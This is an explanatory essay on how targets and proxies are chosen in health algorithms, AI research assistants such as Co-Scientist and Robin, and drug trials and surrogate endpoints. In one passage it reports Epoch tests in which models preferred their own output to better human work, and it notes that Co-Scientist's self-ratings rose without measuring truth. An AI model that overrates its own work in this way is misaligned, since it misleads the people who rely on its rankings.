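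Even the better target is a proxy. The programme is meant for the people who would benefit most from it, and health systems assume these are the people with the greatest needs, but an extra nurse may not be able to help some very ill patients. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* adds that the correction estimated each person's need more accurately but did nothing about the unequal spending behind the error.

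Doctors made many of the final decisions about enrolment, but they did little to correct the algorithm's mistake. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have made it 26.9 per cent.

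### How organisations settle on a target

Cost was an understandable target because the programmes exist partly to save money, insurers already hold detailed spending records, and no single number captures a person's health. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, had already warned that health data measure both the inputs and the outcomes imperfectly, so algorithms can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

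The same two researchers argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021) that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. One reason is that developers usually take the test data from the same records as the training data. If both contain costs, a system that predicts costs will pass the test.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional check of the proxy, because it is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends testing whether a target also predicts related outcomes. Cost would probably have passed that test too, since sicker patients cost more on average. The flaw appears only when somebody thinks to compare patients of different races whose care costs the same.

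In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe in detail how a company picks a target. One of them spent six months with the data science team of a large US technology company, conducting more than 50 interviews and taking over 400 pages of notes. A subsidiary collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car and sold that information to dealers as sales leads. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

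Staff disagreed about what quality meant. They eventually agreed that a good lead was a person whom a particular dealer would finance, which made the dealer's decision the target. But dealers had little reason to tell the company whom they had approved, and few did. The team turned instead to credit scores, which the company had for only about 10 per cent of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476 to 525. Market analysis suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team set out to predict whether each person's score was above 500.

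Many people were in the range around 500, and for them the best model did little better than chance. The team considered buying more data but could not tell whether it would help without buying it first. The company halted the project two months later.

By then the team had moved from quality to dealers' decisions to credit scores, for practical reasons at each step. Nobody openly discussed what the changes meant for people looking for a loan. Almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer when the target was dealers' decisions, but with a cut-off of 500, the company might never pass on a person with a lower score, even if some dealer would have lent to them. Passi and Barocas do not claim that the original target was clearly better, because it could have reproduced the dealers' existing prejudices.

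This is one project at one company, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in others. It suggests that a team can choose a target because of cost and available data before anyone asks whether it is a good one. A more capable model might have handled the overlapping credit ranges better or suggested paying dealers for their records, but it could not have learned from decisions that dealers did not share.

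### Could a capable model notice the mistake?

These cases also support an argument for the developers' side, that deliberate framing by people will matter less as models improve and may sometimes cause the problem. People chose cost as the target, and companies, non-profit hospitals and government agencies all used it. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. A general model trained on this research might have identified the problem with using cost before anyone built the algorithm.

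Asking a current model about the health-cost algorithm would prove little, since the audit is famous and almost certainly in the model's training data. But software can already do part of the checking. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a measure of how much the data on high-risk Black and White patients differ under each possible target. The difference was 0.47 with total cost as the target and statistically indistinguishable from zero with chronic illnesses. The measure can therefore provide a reason to prefer one target over another before anyone uses the algorithm. However, people had supplied the list of targets and decided to compare patients by race, and they already knew the answer in this case.

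Systems that use AI as a researcher are a harder test because they have to come up with their own ideas. Nature's *発見を導く経路*, which introduces two papers on such assistants, explains that they are appealing because no scientist can read fast enough to bring all the relevant knowledge to a problem.

### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a set of AI agents built on Google's Gemini models. A scientist describes a research goal, and the agents generate hypotheses, criticise them, compare them in pairs and rewrite the best ones. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) tracked its work on 203 research goals. The longer the system ran, the higher it rated its own hypotheses on a scoring method borrowed from chess. The researchers acknowledge that these ratings are automatic and do not measure whether a hypothesis is true.

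Human experts were less impressed. They ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary models on 11 research goals, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5. The experts rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

The laboratory results are better evidence. In one project, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed its 30 highest-ranked suggestions and chose five, three of which inhibited leukaemia cells. The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this cancer, even in the laboratory. Experts chose three, and one of them, KIRA6, had an effect.

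KIRA6 inhibited one type of leukaemia cell at about an eighteenth of the dose that inhibited the non-cancerous cells used for comparison. That is promising, but two of the other three types needed roughly five and ten times the dose that affected the non-cancerous cells. Binimetinib, one of the first three successes, also worked at very low doses in most of the cells. In an earlier Phase II trial, however, it did little by itself for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested trying it in newly diagnosed patients instead, but nobody can tell from cells in a dish whether that would work.

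In a second project, scientists asked Co-Scientist for ways to treat liver scarring. It proposed three kinds of molecule to target, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. One of the drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already use to treat a type of cancer.

The third project came closest to testing scientific insight. Researchers had discovered, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. They gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses. The system could not have read the answer in their paper. But the researchers had given it a question they knew was important and had an answer, and finding such a question is a large part of research.

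### Robin and an eye disease

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, chose more of its target itself. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, along with a laboratory test for each. A language model then compared the proposals in pairs. The winning proposal was to help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, which they do less well in people with the disease.

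Robin had therefore chosen a proxy, the amount of material these cells take in. It then read about 400 more papers and suggested 30 drugs. The researchers tested the top five and returned the data for Robin to analyse. One compound worked, though a paper in Robin's search had already reported a similar effect. After a second round of ten drugs, the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan use for glaucoma and which nobody had previously proposed for dry macular degeneration.

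Robin's analysis showed that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same data showed a 1.75-fold increase. A scientist deciding whether to pay for the next experiment would want to know which was right. Ghareeb and colleagues write that Robin's analysis component still depends heavily on instructions from experts.

The researchers also changed the proxy. Robin had recommended measuring how well the cells took in fragments of light-sensitive cells, as they do in the eye, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. This may have been a sensible shortcut, but it added another step between the measurement and a patient's sight. Neither Robin nor the researchers had shown that the drug would slow vision loss.

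*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), which discusses 2026 papers on both systems, warns that people can mistake an experiment-ready idea for a discovery. A newer system, OpenScientist, also starts from questions that a scientist defines. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, report that it completed analyses in minutes that take people months, and that it built a model from blood proteins that predicted survival in a group of patients whose data it had not seen. Experts evaluated the system in five case studies. The survival result is impressive because the model predicted the outcome itself rather than a proxy, but people had chosen that outcome.

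### When researchers carried out AI ideas

Experts who read a hypothesis can only guess how it will turn out. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University have studied how misleading those guesses can be. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than 100 specialists in language technology to write research ideas or review them. The reviewers, who did not know whether a person or a model had written each idea, rated the model's ideas as more novel than the specialists' but slightly less feasible.

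In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers had 43 specialists carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources. Each specialist spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other specialists reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their earlier lead, and on several measures the human ideas scored higher.

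This is a reason to be cautious about the scores that experts gave Co-Scientist for novelty and impact, since they rated its ideas before anyone had carried them out. It also casts doubt on human judgement, because the reviewers who overrated the AI ideas were specialists. However, the study covered only about 20 ideas from each source, used a model from 2024, and looked at a field where one person can test an idea in a few weeks.

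Epoch AI's November 2026 tests suggest that newer models still have related weaknesses. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent when measured against the standard Epoch expects of employees, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. High scores on tests with checkable answers are therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model handles open-ended work. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in any system that ranks its own ideas.

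METR, however, reported in the same month that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on tasks with checkable answers. On its largely software tasks, the length of task that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold in a year. METR gives no comparable rate for choosing a research question, so nobody can say when models will catch up with Epoch's staff. But the weaknesses Epoch found are a poor guide to what models will be unable to do in 2028.

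People had usually posed the problems behind the mathematical results of 2026, so those results do not settle whether capability is enough without deliberate problem framing. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and two computer scientists proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis around 1999. Mathematicians had agreed for generations that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth having. The AI systems must still have chosen many smaller goals themselves, such as which intermediate results to try to prove. They could also find out quickly whether a step was correct.

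Zitnik (2026) argues in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that even a slow and costly biomedical test gives only part of the answer, so an AI system gets little feedback about which of its goals were worth pursuing. Hassabis's criteria for choosing scientific problems favour mathematics for much the same reason.

### Proposing, judging and adopting

Choosing a target requires someone to propose it, someone to judge whether it is a good proxy, and someone with the authority to adopt it. The table shows who filled each role in the cases above.

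| Case | Who proposed the target | Who judged it | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-cost algorithm | The manufacturer, then outside researchers | Outside researchers with hospital data | The manufacturer and its customers |
| Car finance leads | Business staff | Business staff and data scientists | The company |
| Co-Scientist | Scientists set the goal, and the system proposed drugs and mechanisms | The system ranked its ideas, and experts chose which to test | The scientists |
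| Robin | People named the disease, and Robin chose the cell process | A language model ranked the options, and people ran the tests | The researchers |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | Mathematicians, over more than a century | Anyone who wanted to work on it |

AI has made the most progress at proposing what to study. Given the name of a disease, Robin proposed something a laboratory could measure, which is part of framing a problem. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) describes another system in which people enter a broad research problem and AI agents narrow it to a specific question. Experts still supply the broad problem in most of these systems, and they know things nobody has written down. Deborah Raji told Science News that people who evaluate medical AI should interview experts about how work is actually done, and that tests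 based on doctors' knowledge leave out what nurses and other staff know.

A fair test of how well a model proposes targets would use targets whose flaws nobody has published. Auditors could examine 50 algorithms in use, keep their findings secret, and give a model and a group of experts the same documents and data. Some of the algorithms should have sound targets, because a model that flagged everything would find every flaw. If the model found as many real flaws as the experts with no more false alarms, and suggested replacements that tracked people's needs better, organisations would no longer need experts for this job.

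The evidence on judging is weaker. Four of the eight single drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for leukaemia had an effect in cells, but experts had picked those eight from longer lists, so it is unclear whether the success came from the system's ideas or the experts' selection. Researchers could find out by testing the system's own top choices alongside the experts' choices, without telling the laboratory which were which. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50 and 70 per cent, they would need about 93 drugs in each group. Testing that many is feasible in cells.

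Such an experiment would still only show who is better at predicting results in cells. Judging whether cells are a good proxy for patients requires results from patients, as it does for the surrogate endpoints used in trials. Experts would no longer need to judge medical targets if models proved at least as accurate as they are, across many diseases, at predicting which proxies reflect results in patients. The models' predictions would have to be recorded before the trials began. Until then, Zitnik expects scientists to choose which experiments to pursue, with AI tracking how each result bears on each hypothesis.

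Being right about a target does not give anyone the authority to choose it. Obermeyer and colleagues had identified a better target, but they needed the manufacturer to change the product. In the retrained versions, patients selected for illness accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for those selected for cost, so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money could reasonably have preferred the old target. A model can set out that trade-off clearly, perhaps better than a consultant. But the choice between saving money and treating illness belongs to the people responsible for the programme, and neither a model nor medical experts have the authority to make it alone.

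Those people could delegate some of the decision if they had evidence that it was safe. A health system could let a model revise the target within agreed limits at a randomly chosen half of its clinics, leave the target to its usual committee at the other half, and compare patients' health a year or two later. It would have to choose the measure of health before the trial and keep the model from changing it.

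## How incentives and trial rules decide which diseases get treatments

The manufacturer of the health-cost algorithm could adopt a better target using data it already had. A drug company has less freedom, because the regulator decides which endpoints to accept, and some take far longer to measure than others. Companies know this before they choose a disease, so trial rules affect which diseases they study.

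### Cancers that take a long time to study

A new cancer drug usually has to be shown to help patients live longer, and the time this takes depends on how long they live without it. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. The first tested a drug in men whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body. Researchers followed them for about a year, and the trial took three years. The second tested a treatment in men whose cancer had not spread. Researchers followed them for about nine years, and the trial took 18 years. A private company funded the first trial, and the US National Cancer Institute funded the second.

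Companies have two reasons to prefer short trials. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file soon after discovering a drug, so each year of testing takes away a year of sales without competition. Managers may also care too much about early profits. Even a few months can be worth a lot of money. The FDA gives some companies vouchers that shorten its review of a drug by four to six months, and these routinely sell for over $100 million, according to *Proxy Praxis* (2025), a series from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

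Budish and his co-authors counted the cancer trials in a US government registry from 1973 to 2011 and compared the numbers with patients' survival.

| Patients in the trial | Share who survive five years | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned | Very low | 17,679 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
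| People without cancer (prevention) | Not applicable | 523 |

Adjusting for the years of life lost at each stage made little difference. Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials. But early cancers might attract fewer trials because they are scientifically harder to treat, or because patients with deadly cancers are more desperate for new drugs.

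### What blood cancers show

Budish and colleagues separated these explanations by using the fact that regulators treat blood cancers differently. Doctors can tell from blood and bone marrow whether leukaemia is in remission, and the FDA accepts remission as a surrogate endpoint. Surrogates supported 92 per cent of the blood cancer approvals in their data and 53 per cent of the others. A trial for a slow-moving blood cancer can therefore finish long before anyone knows how long the patients will live.

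The shortage of trials in slow-moving cancers does not extend to blood cancers, which is evidence against science or demand as the cause. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 112 per cent more trials than other cancers. Teslo and the Institute for Progress both describe this figure as extra private investment, but it is a count of trials by all sponsors, public and private. The difference falls to 78 or 59 per cent after adjusting for market size, depending on the measure used.

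The deadliest blood cancers had about as many trials as other deadly cancers. This suggests that ease of research doesn't explain the extra trials for other blood cancers, even though taking a blood sample is easier than cutting out part of a lung. The comparison is a good check, but it would miss an advantage that applied only to slow-moving blood cancers.

Another objection is that even a government concerned only with patients would favour quick trials, because they help people sooner. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. For every ten-percentage-point increase in survival rate, the number of publicly funded trials fell by about 9 per cent and the number of privately funded ones by about 13 per cent. Public funders paid for essentially all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor. Private companies seem to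 avoid long projects more than public funders do, but about half the trials in the registry had no recorded sponsor.

The extra research appears to have helped patients. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while for other cancers it improved mostly for the deadlier ones. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long development times.

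They also estimate, in what they call a rough back-of-the-envelope calculation, that shortening the path to market by one year raises research investment by 7 to 23 per cent. If that compounds, the two years that Novartis hopes AI will save in the laboratory would raise investment by 14 to 51 per cent. The time would have to be saved after the company files its patent, because finding the molecule faster doesn't lengthen the period of protected sales. The estimate rests on one comparison between types of cancer, without randomly assigned endpoints. It counts trials regardless of size or cost, and it cannot separate the effect of patents from that of managers' impatience.

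Even with those limits, this is some of the best evidence that companies don't direct research to wherever patients need it most. Teslo expects better AI-designed drugs to follow the same pattern, favouring diseases where trials produce results quickly while ageing and other slow conditions fall behind. A more capable model would not change that by itself, because the company using it would face the same limited patent life.

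### Osteoporosis: good drugs and unaffordable trials

Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drugs in late development, and one of those was still in Phase II when the Institute for Progress published its case study of the disease. The number is small even though osteoporosis looks like an attractive disease for a drug company to treat. More than 10 million Americans have it, a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year, and tests in rats are a good guide to which drugs will work.

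Both sources attribute the problem to the cost of trials that count fractures. A trial with 10,000 to 16,000 participants costs at least $500 million, and sometimes more than $1 billion. Merck spent 12 years on the drug odanacatib and enrolled more than 16,000 women. The drug reduced fractures, but a later analysis found that it raised the risk of stroke, and Merck abandoned it after spending about $1.6 billion in today's money.

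The argument is persuasive, but part of it is weaker than it looks. Teslo attributes a Phase III success rate of 83.7 per cent to the rat model. The trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology cites a commercial database's figure of 83 per cent for osteoporosis after menopause, but also cites 67 per cent for osteoporosis in general. A high success rate could also mean that companies run such an expensive trial only when they are already nearly sure of the result.

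Besides the cost of trials, poor sales prospects deter companies from developing osteoporosis drugs. Fewer than 15 per cent of patients who break a bone get any drug for osteoporosis, and doctors tend to prescribe older, weaker ones. Romosozumab, which the FDA approved in 2019, sold poorly because it was expensive, had to be injected and carried a warning about heart risks. A company that halved the cost of its trial would still have to persuade doctors to prescribe the drug.

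### Twelve years to change one endpoint

Doctors have measured bone density routinely since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial records it. If density predicted fractures well enough, a trial could measure it instead of counting fractures and would need only 500 to 1,000 people. In 2013 Mary Bouxsein, a professor at Harvard Medical School, and other academics founded a project called SABRE to find out whether it does.

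The researchers used data from existing experiments, but assembling it took them until 2018. Companies had merged or sold their drugs, so the researchers had to work out who owned each dataset and then negotiate its transfer with lawyers. According to a Business Wire release, the final collection covered 52 trials with more than 160,000 participants, with data donated by more than ten companies and the US National Institutes of Health.

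The analysis compared trials to see whether the drugs that raised bone density most also prevented the most fractures. If they did, density would be a useful guide to drugs not yet tested against fractures. For both spinal and non-spinal fractures, at least one measure of density explained more than 65 per cent of the variation between trials, a level researchers often treat as evidence of a strong surrogate.

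The regulatory stage took another seven years. SABRE sent its first letter to the FDA in 2018, and the agency accepted its full plan in 2022. In March 2024, the FDA promised a ruling within ten months, according to the society of bone researchers that supported the project (ASBMR, 2024). The ruling came on 19 December 2025, about 11 months late. It made SABRE's proposed measure the first surrogate endpoint to qualify under a programme Congress created in 2016.

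Under the FDA's decision, a Phase III trial can use the change in hip bone density over 24 months instead of fractures. The decision covers women past menopause with osteoporosis who are at risk of a fracture. Any company can use this measure in such a trial.

That last feature helps to explain the delay. SABRE ran on about $2 million over more than a decade, some of it from the National Dairy Council. If one trial now costs $100 million instead of $500 million, the saving is 200 times SABRE's budget. But whichever company runs the trial gets the saving, even if it contributed nothing to SABRE, so no single company had much reason to fund the work. Only two of the five surrogates now in the FDA's programme have private sponsors. Both are based on liver stiffness, and in both cases the sponsor owns the device that measures it.

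A capable AI model could have sped up parts of this by cleaning the data, drafting the legal agreements and preparing the submissions, and the researchers say that more staff would have helped. But it could not have made a company hand over its records or the FDA meet its own deadline. Bone density was also an unusually easy case, because SABRE only had to collect data from trials that had already been run. For a new marker, somebody has to run those trials first.

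The first company to benefit, Entera Bio, is developing a tablet that builds bone. Entera Bio (2026) says the FDA has accepted a single trial of about 750 women, with hip density at 12 months as the main endpoint. The company planned to start the trial in late 2026 and expects results in the second half of 2028. The FDA had agreed to Entera's use of bone density as an endpoint in July 2025, before the general ruling, and the 12-month measurement is earlier than the ruling allows. Entera is also relying on existing evidence about Forteo, an injected form of the same drug. A company with a new molecule might not get such generous terms.

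The timing suggests that investors responded quickly to the FDA's position. Globes' *Entera Bio raises $275m for Phase III osteoporosis drug trial* (2026) reports that Entera, then worth $101 million on the stock market, raised $275 million a month after announcing that position. This fits what Budish and colleagues would predict, but Entera had also replaced most of its management and its other drugs in recent years, and one company's fundraising can't show what caused it.

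The smaller trial is more likely to miss side effects. One that affects one woman in a thousand has only about a 53 per cent chance of appearing at least once among 750 women, and the trial's chance of detecting it is lower still because some of the women will get a placebo. Odanacatib strengthened bone, but a trial of this size would very probably have missed the extra strokes among women who took it. Regulators could ask companies to follow women for years after approval, but then some patients would take the drug before anyone knew about the harm.

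### A treatment for one child

A company developing an osteoporosis drug can at least hope to sell it to millions of people. KJ Muldoon ("baby KJ"), born in 2024, had such a rare disease and such specific mutations that his treatment had a market of one. He lacked a working version of a liver enzyme that clears ammonia from the blood. About half of babies with the severe form of the disease die in early infancy.

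A team in Philadelphia led by Rebecca Ahrens-Nicklas and Kiran Musunuru took six months to design, make and test a gene editor that corrects one of a patient's mutations. He received the first of three doses in February 2025. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medicine to control his ammonia, and he went home that summer. His doctors have been careful not to call it a cure. They can't safely biopsy his liver to count the corrected cells, and nobody knows how long the effect will last.

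The next child will probably have a different mutation. Most of the treatment can stay the same, including the editing enzyme and the fatty particles that carry it to the liver, but the short strand of RNA that guides the editor has to change. Whether anyone can afford to make the new version depends largely on how regulators define the product. Developers have to repeat expensive safety and manufacturing tests for every child if regulators treat each version as a new drug, but can do most of that work once if regulators treat the shared parts as a platform.

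The FDA has moved towards the second approach. In November 2025 its leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism pathway", and in February 2026 the agency published nonbinding draft guidance on it. A developer could seek approval with results from a handful of patients if the disease has a known genetic cause, the therapy acts on that cause, and doctors know well how untreated patients fare. Five months after the draft appeared, Teslo was still complaining about manufacturing costs.

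AI could help choose the guide strand and predict where a gene editor might cut by mistake. In KJ's case, people did this work in months, and the remaining delay came from other steps. A model that found a much cheaper way to manufacture these treatments would matter more.

### China's early trials

Teslo regards China as a natural experiment in faster trials. She writes that Chinese biotechnology companies now account for more than half of the deals in which large Western drug companies license new medicines, up from none a decade ago.

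Companies in China once waited a year or more for permission to begin a trial. Since 2018 they have been able to start if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, and in 2025 the regulator shortened the wait to 30 working days for some innovative drugs. Doctors at Chinese hospitals can also start small early trials of their own after a local review, so a company can see how a drug behaves in a few patients before it commits to a formal programme.

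This is a much weaker natural experiment than AlphaFold's release because much else changed in China at the same time. Scientists returned from American laboratories, Hong Kong's stock exchange began to accept biotechnology companies with no revenue, and the government spent heavily on the industry. China also has lower wages and large hospitals with many patients in one place. The official waiting time can't explain China's whole advantage over the United States, where a company may begin a trial 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects. Hospital-led trials and quicker recruitment are more likely reasons.

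Licensing deals are also a proxy, because they show what Western companies want to buy, not whether patients live longer. Those companies may want a cheaper or slightly better drug against a familiar target. A better test would take Chinese drugs that qualified for the faster route and similar ones that did not, and follow both groups through Phase III. If the drugs with early patient data failed less often, that would support Teslo's claim that quick human trials improve later choices.

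### Four ways to speed up trials

Teslo wants the United States to copy Australia's system for early trials, in which an ethics committee reviews most trials and the sponsor only has to notify the national regulator, which can inspect or stop them. She says Australian sites can begin dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones, but her figure comes from informal interviews with people in the industry. Some of the American delay is time companies spend preparing their applications rather than waiting for a decision. She would let the FDA keep control over high-risk cases such as new gene therapies, so the change might do little for children like KJ.

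The FDA has concentrated on later trials. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian statistics, a method that lets researchers combine a new trial's results with earlier evidence. A company testing a drug in children could then use some of its data from adults and recruit fewer children. In February the agency's leaders wrote that one large trial, with supporting evidence, would replace two trials as the usual basis for approval. That would have mattered a great deal for osteoporosis, since romosozumab needed two main trials with over 11,000 participants in total. Drugs that began testing under these policies have not had time to reach approval, so no evidence yet shows whether the policies lead to better drugs or only quicker decisions.

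Amodei wants regulators to set standards now for accepting computer simulations. He lists parts of drug testing that a model might replace or shrink, including toxicity studies in several animal species, trials of many different doses, and some control groups, for which records of past patients could substitute. He also wants new surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and brain diseases, and faster approval for drugs that work extremely well.

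| Change | What it would speed up | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Notification for early trials, as in Australia | The start of Phase I | The length and cost of Phase III |
| One main trial and Bayesian statistics (FDA) | Recruitment for late trials | The wait for each patient's outcome |
| Simulations in place of some tests (Amodei) | Animal studies, choice of dose, control groups | The need to check the simulation against patients |
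| Validated surrogate endpoints (Teslo and Amodei) | The wait for outcomes | The search for rare or late side effects |

In osteoporosis, requiring one main trial instead of two would have reduced the number of participants, but only a surrogate endpoint would have shortened the wait for fractures. Locasale would point out that all four changes might fail to help with a disease that nobody understands. Faster Phase I trials would at least produce human data to learn from.

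Starting Phase I trials sooner through notification mainly affects the safety of a few dozen volunteers, because the drug still has to pass Phase III. A surrogate endpoint changes the evidence for approval, so a bad one can expose every future patient to a drug that does nothing.

### When the surrogate is wrong

Alzheimer's disease is the best-known example. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab because it cleared amyloid, a protein that forms clumps in patients' brains. Several large trials of other drugs had already shown that removing amyloid did not reliably slow memory loss. The agency still judged the reduction "reasonably likely" to help patients, which is the legal standard for accelerated approval.

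Three of the FDA's outside advisers resigned. The drug's list price was $56,000 a year. It caused brain swelling in about a third of trial patients on the high dose, usually without symptoms. Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, restricted coverage, and the company later withdrew the drug. A congressional investigation criticised the science and the approval process.

The surrogate may not have been entirely wrong. Lecanemab, a later drug that also clears amyloid, had a real but small effect, slowing decline by 27 per cent compared with placebo in an 18-month trial. That trial measured patients' memory and daily functioning, which the FDA did not have to consider in its aducanumab decision. The aducanumab decision is also a problem for Amodei's list, because he thinks new surrogates are most important for brain diseases, where the FDA's judgement has been worst.

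Bone density failed as a surrogate for fracture risk in the 1990s, when researchers found that fluoride raised density without preventing fractures. Fluoride had changed the mineral in the bone, making it denser but more brittle. The Institute for Progress argues that modern animal tests would catch such a drug before it reached patients. They probably would, but the fluoride case shows why a surrogate that is reliable for existing types of drug may not be reliable for the "entirely new" therapies that Amodei expects AI to invent.

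A surrogate that works in one cancer can also fail in another. The time before a tumour grows predicts survival well in advanced bowel cancer but poorly in breast cancer. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, and later withdrew the approval. Even in blood cancers, the use of surrogates is less settled than Budish and colleagues suggest. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* found that only 12 per cent of such trials use survival as their main endpoint, compared with 35 per cent in solid tumours, and criticised researchers for using it so rarely.

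Regulators often accept surrogates without checking that they predict how patients fare. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, nobody had published a combined analysis of trials showing that a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on patients. Only three had consistently strong support. The FDA demanded 12 years of work for bone density while it kept accepting older surrogates with much less evidence.

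This evidence is a good argument against lower standards, but not against surrogates that have passed a test like SABRE's. AI could help, for instance by auditing all 37 once companies released their trial data. For drugs already approved on a weak surrogate, the important step is to finish the follow-up trial and act on the results. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA require such a trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

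### Paying for a solution in advance

Even with better rules, some treatments have no paying customer. An advance market commitment can address this. It is a buyer's promise to purchase a product that no one has made yet if it meets a stated standard.

The largest test was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion. Companies that agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose would receive about that much again per dose for some of the supply. The sponsors first had to frame the problem by writing down what they would pay for, including which strains a vaccine had to cover.

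Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder, economists who helped design the commitment, reported in 2020 that pneumococcal vaccination in poor countries caught up with the world average about five years sooner than rotavirus vaccination, which had no such commitment. This is at most weak evidence that the commitment sped up vaccination, because the two vaccines differed in other ways, including problems with supply. The companies had nearly finished developing their first vaccines when the commitment began, so it mostly paid for factories and low prices. It is unknown whether a similar commitment would lead companies to develop a drug that nobody yet knows how to make, and sponsors would find it much harder to write the standard a product must meet when the goal is distant.

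A related scheme pays for antibiotics that doctors have to use sparingly. Since 2022, England's health service has paid a fixed annual fee for two of them, no matter how few patients need them. Their makers no longer lose money when doctors hold the drugs back, but payments from one country alone are too small to support a new antibiotic.

### Choosing which problems to fund

Some useful work is too large for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a company. SABRE was this kind of project, and academics ran it alongside their teaching. Focused research organisations are non-profits set up to do such work. Each has a full-time team, a budget of tens of millions of dollars and about five years to build one tool or dataset. The non-profit Convergent Research has started several since 2021. One maps the wiring of brains, another tests approved drugs against a wide range of human proteins,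 and a third maintains Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

These organisations have so far produced tools and data, as they intended. Lean gives mathematicians and AI systems the quick, reliable feedback that medicine mostly lacks. Nobody has yet shown that any of these organisations has improved patients' health, and a map of the brain is many steps away from doing so.

The US government has tried naming the problems itself through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025. The mission directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform from the data and computers of its national laboratories. The order required the department to list at least 20 challenges of national importance and revise the list every year. The six priority areas include biotechnology, nuclear energy, semiconductors and critical materials. The order also set a deadline of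 270 days for demonstrating the platform on at least one challenge. Meeting that deadline would be evidence of the platform's capability, but solving the challenge could take much longer.

ARPA-H, a government research agency, is working on a narrower problem that bears directly on Amodei's hopes for ageing. Its PROSPR programme pays for the evidence needed to establish "intrinsic capacity" as a surrogate endpoint. Intrinsic capacity is a combined score for movement, thinking, mood, energy and the senses. The Institute for Progress knows of no other government programme like it and warns that qualifying a truly new marker could take decades.

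AI companies and their founders could pay for much more of this. OpenAI's non-profit foundation announced in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, started earliest, promising in 2016 to spend $3 billion over ten years towards curing, preventing or managing all disease by the end of the century. Their best-known results are research institutes and large public datasets, including measurements from many millions of single cells that other scientists now use to train AI models.

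OpenAI's foundation could fund 12,500 projects the size of SABRE with the sum it has announced. Far fewer well-defined proposals are waiting for money, and somebody would have to find them, decide which markers matter to patients and persuade companies to share what they know. Spending the whole amount on designing more molecules would add to the part of drug development that investors already pay for.

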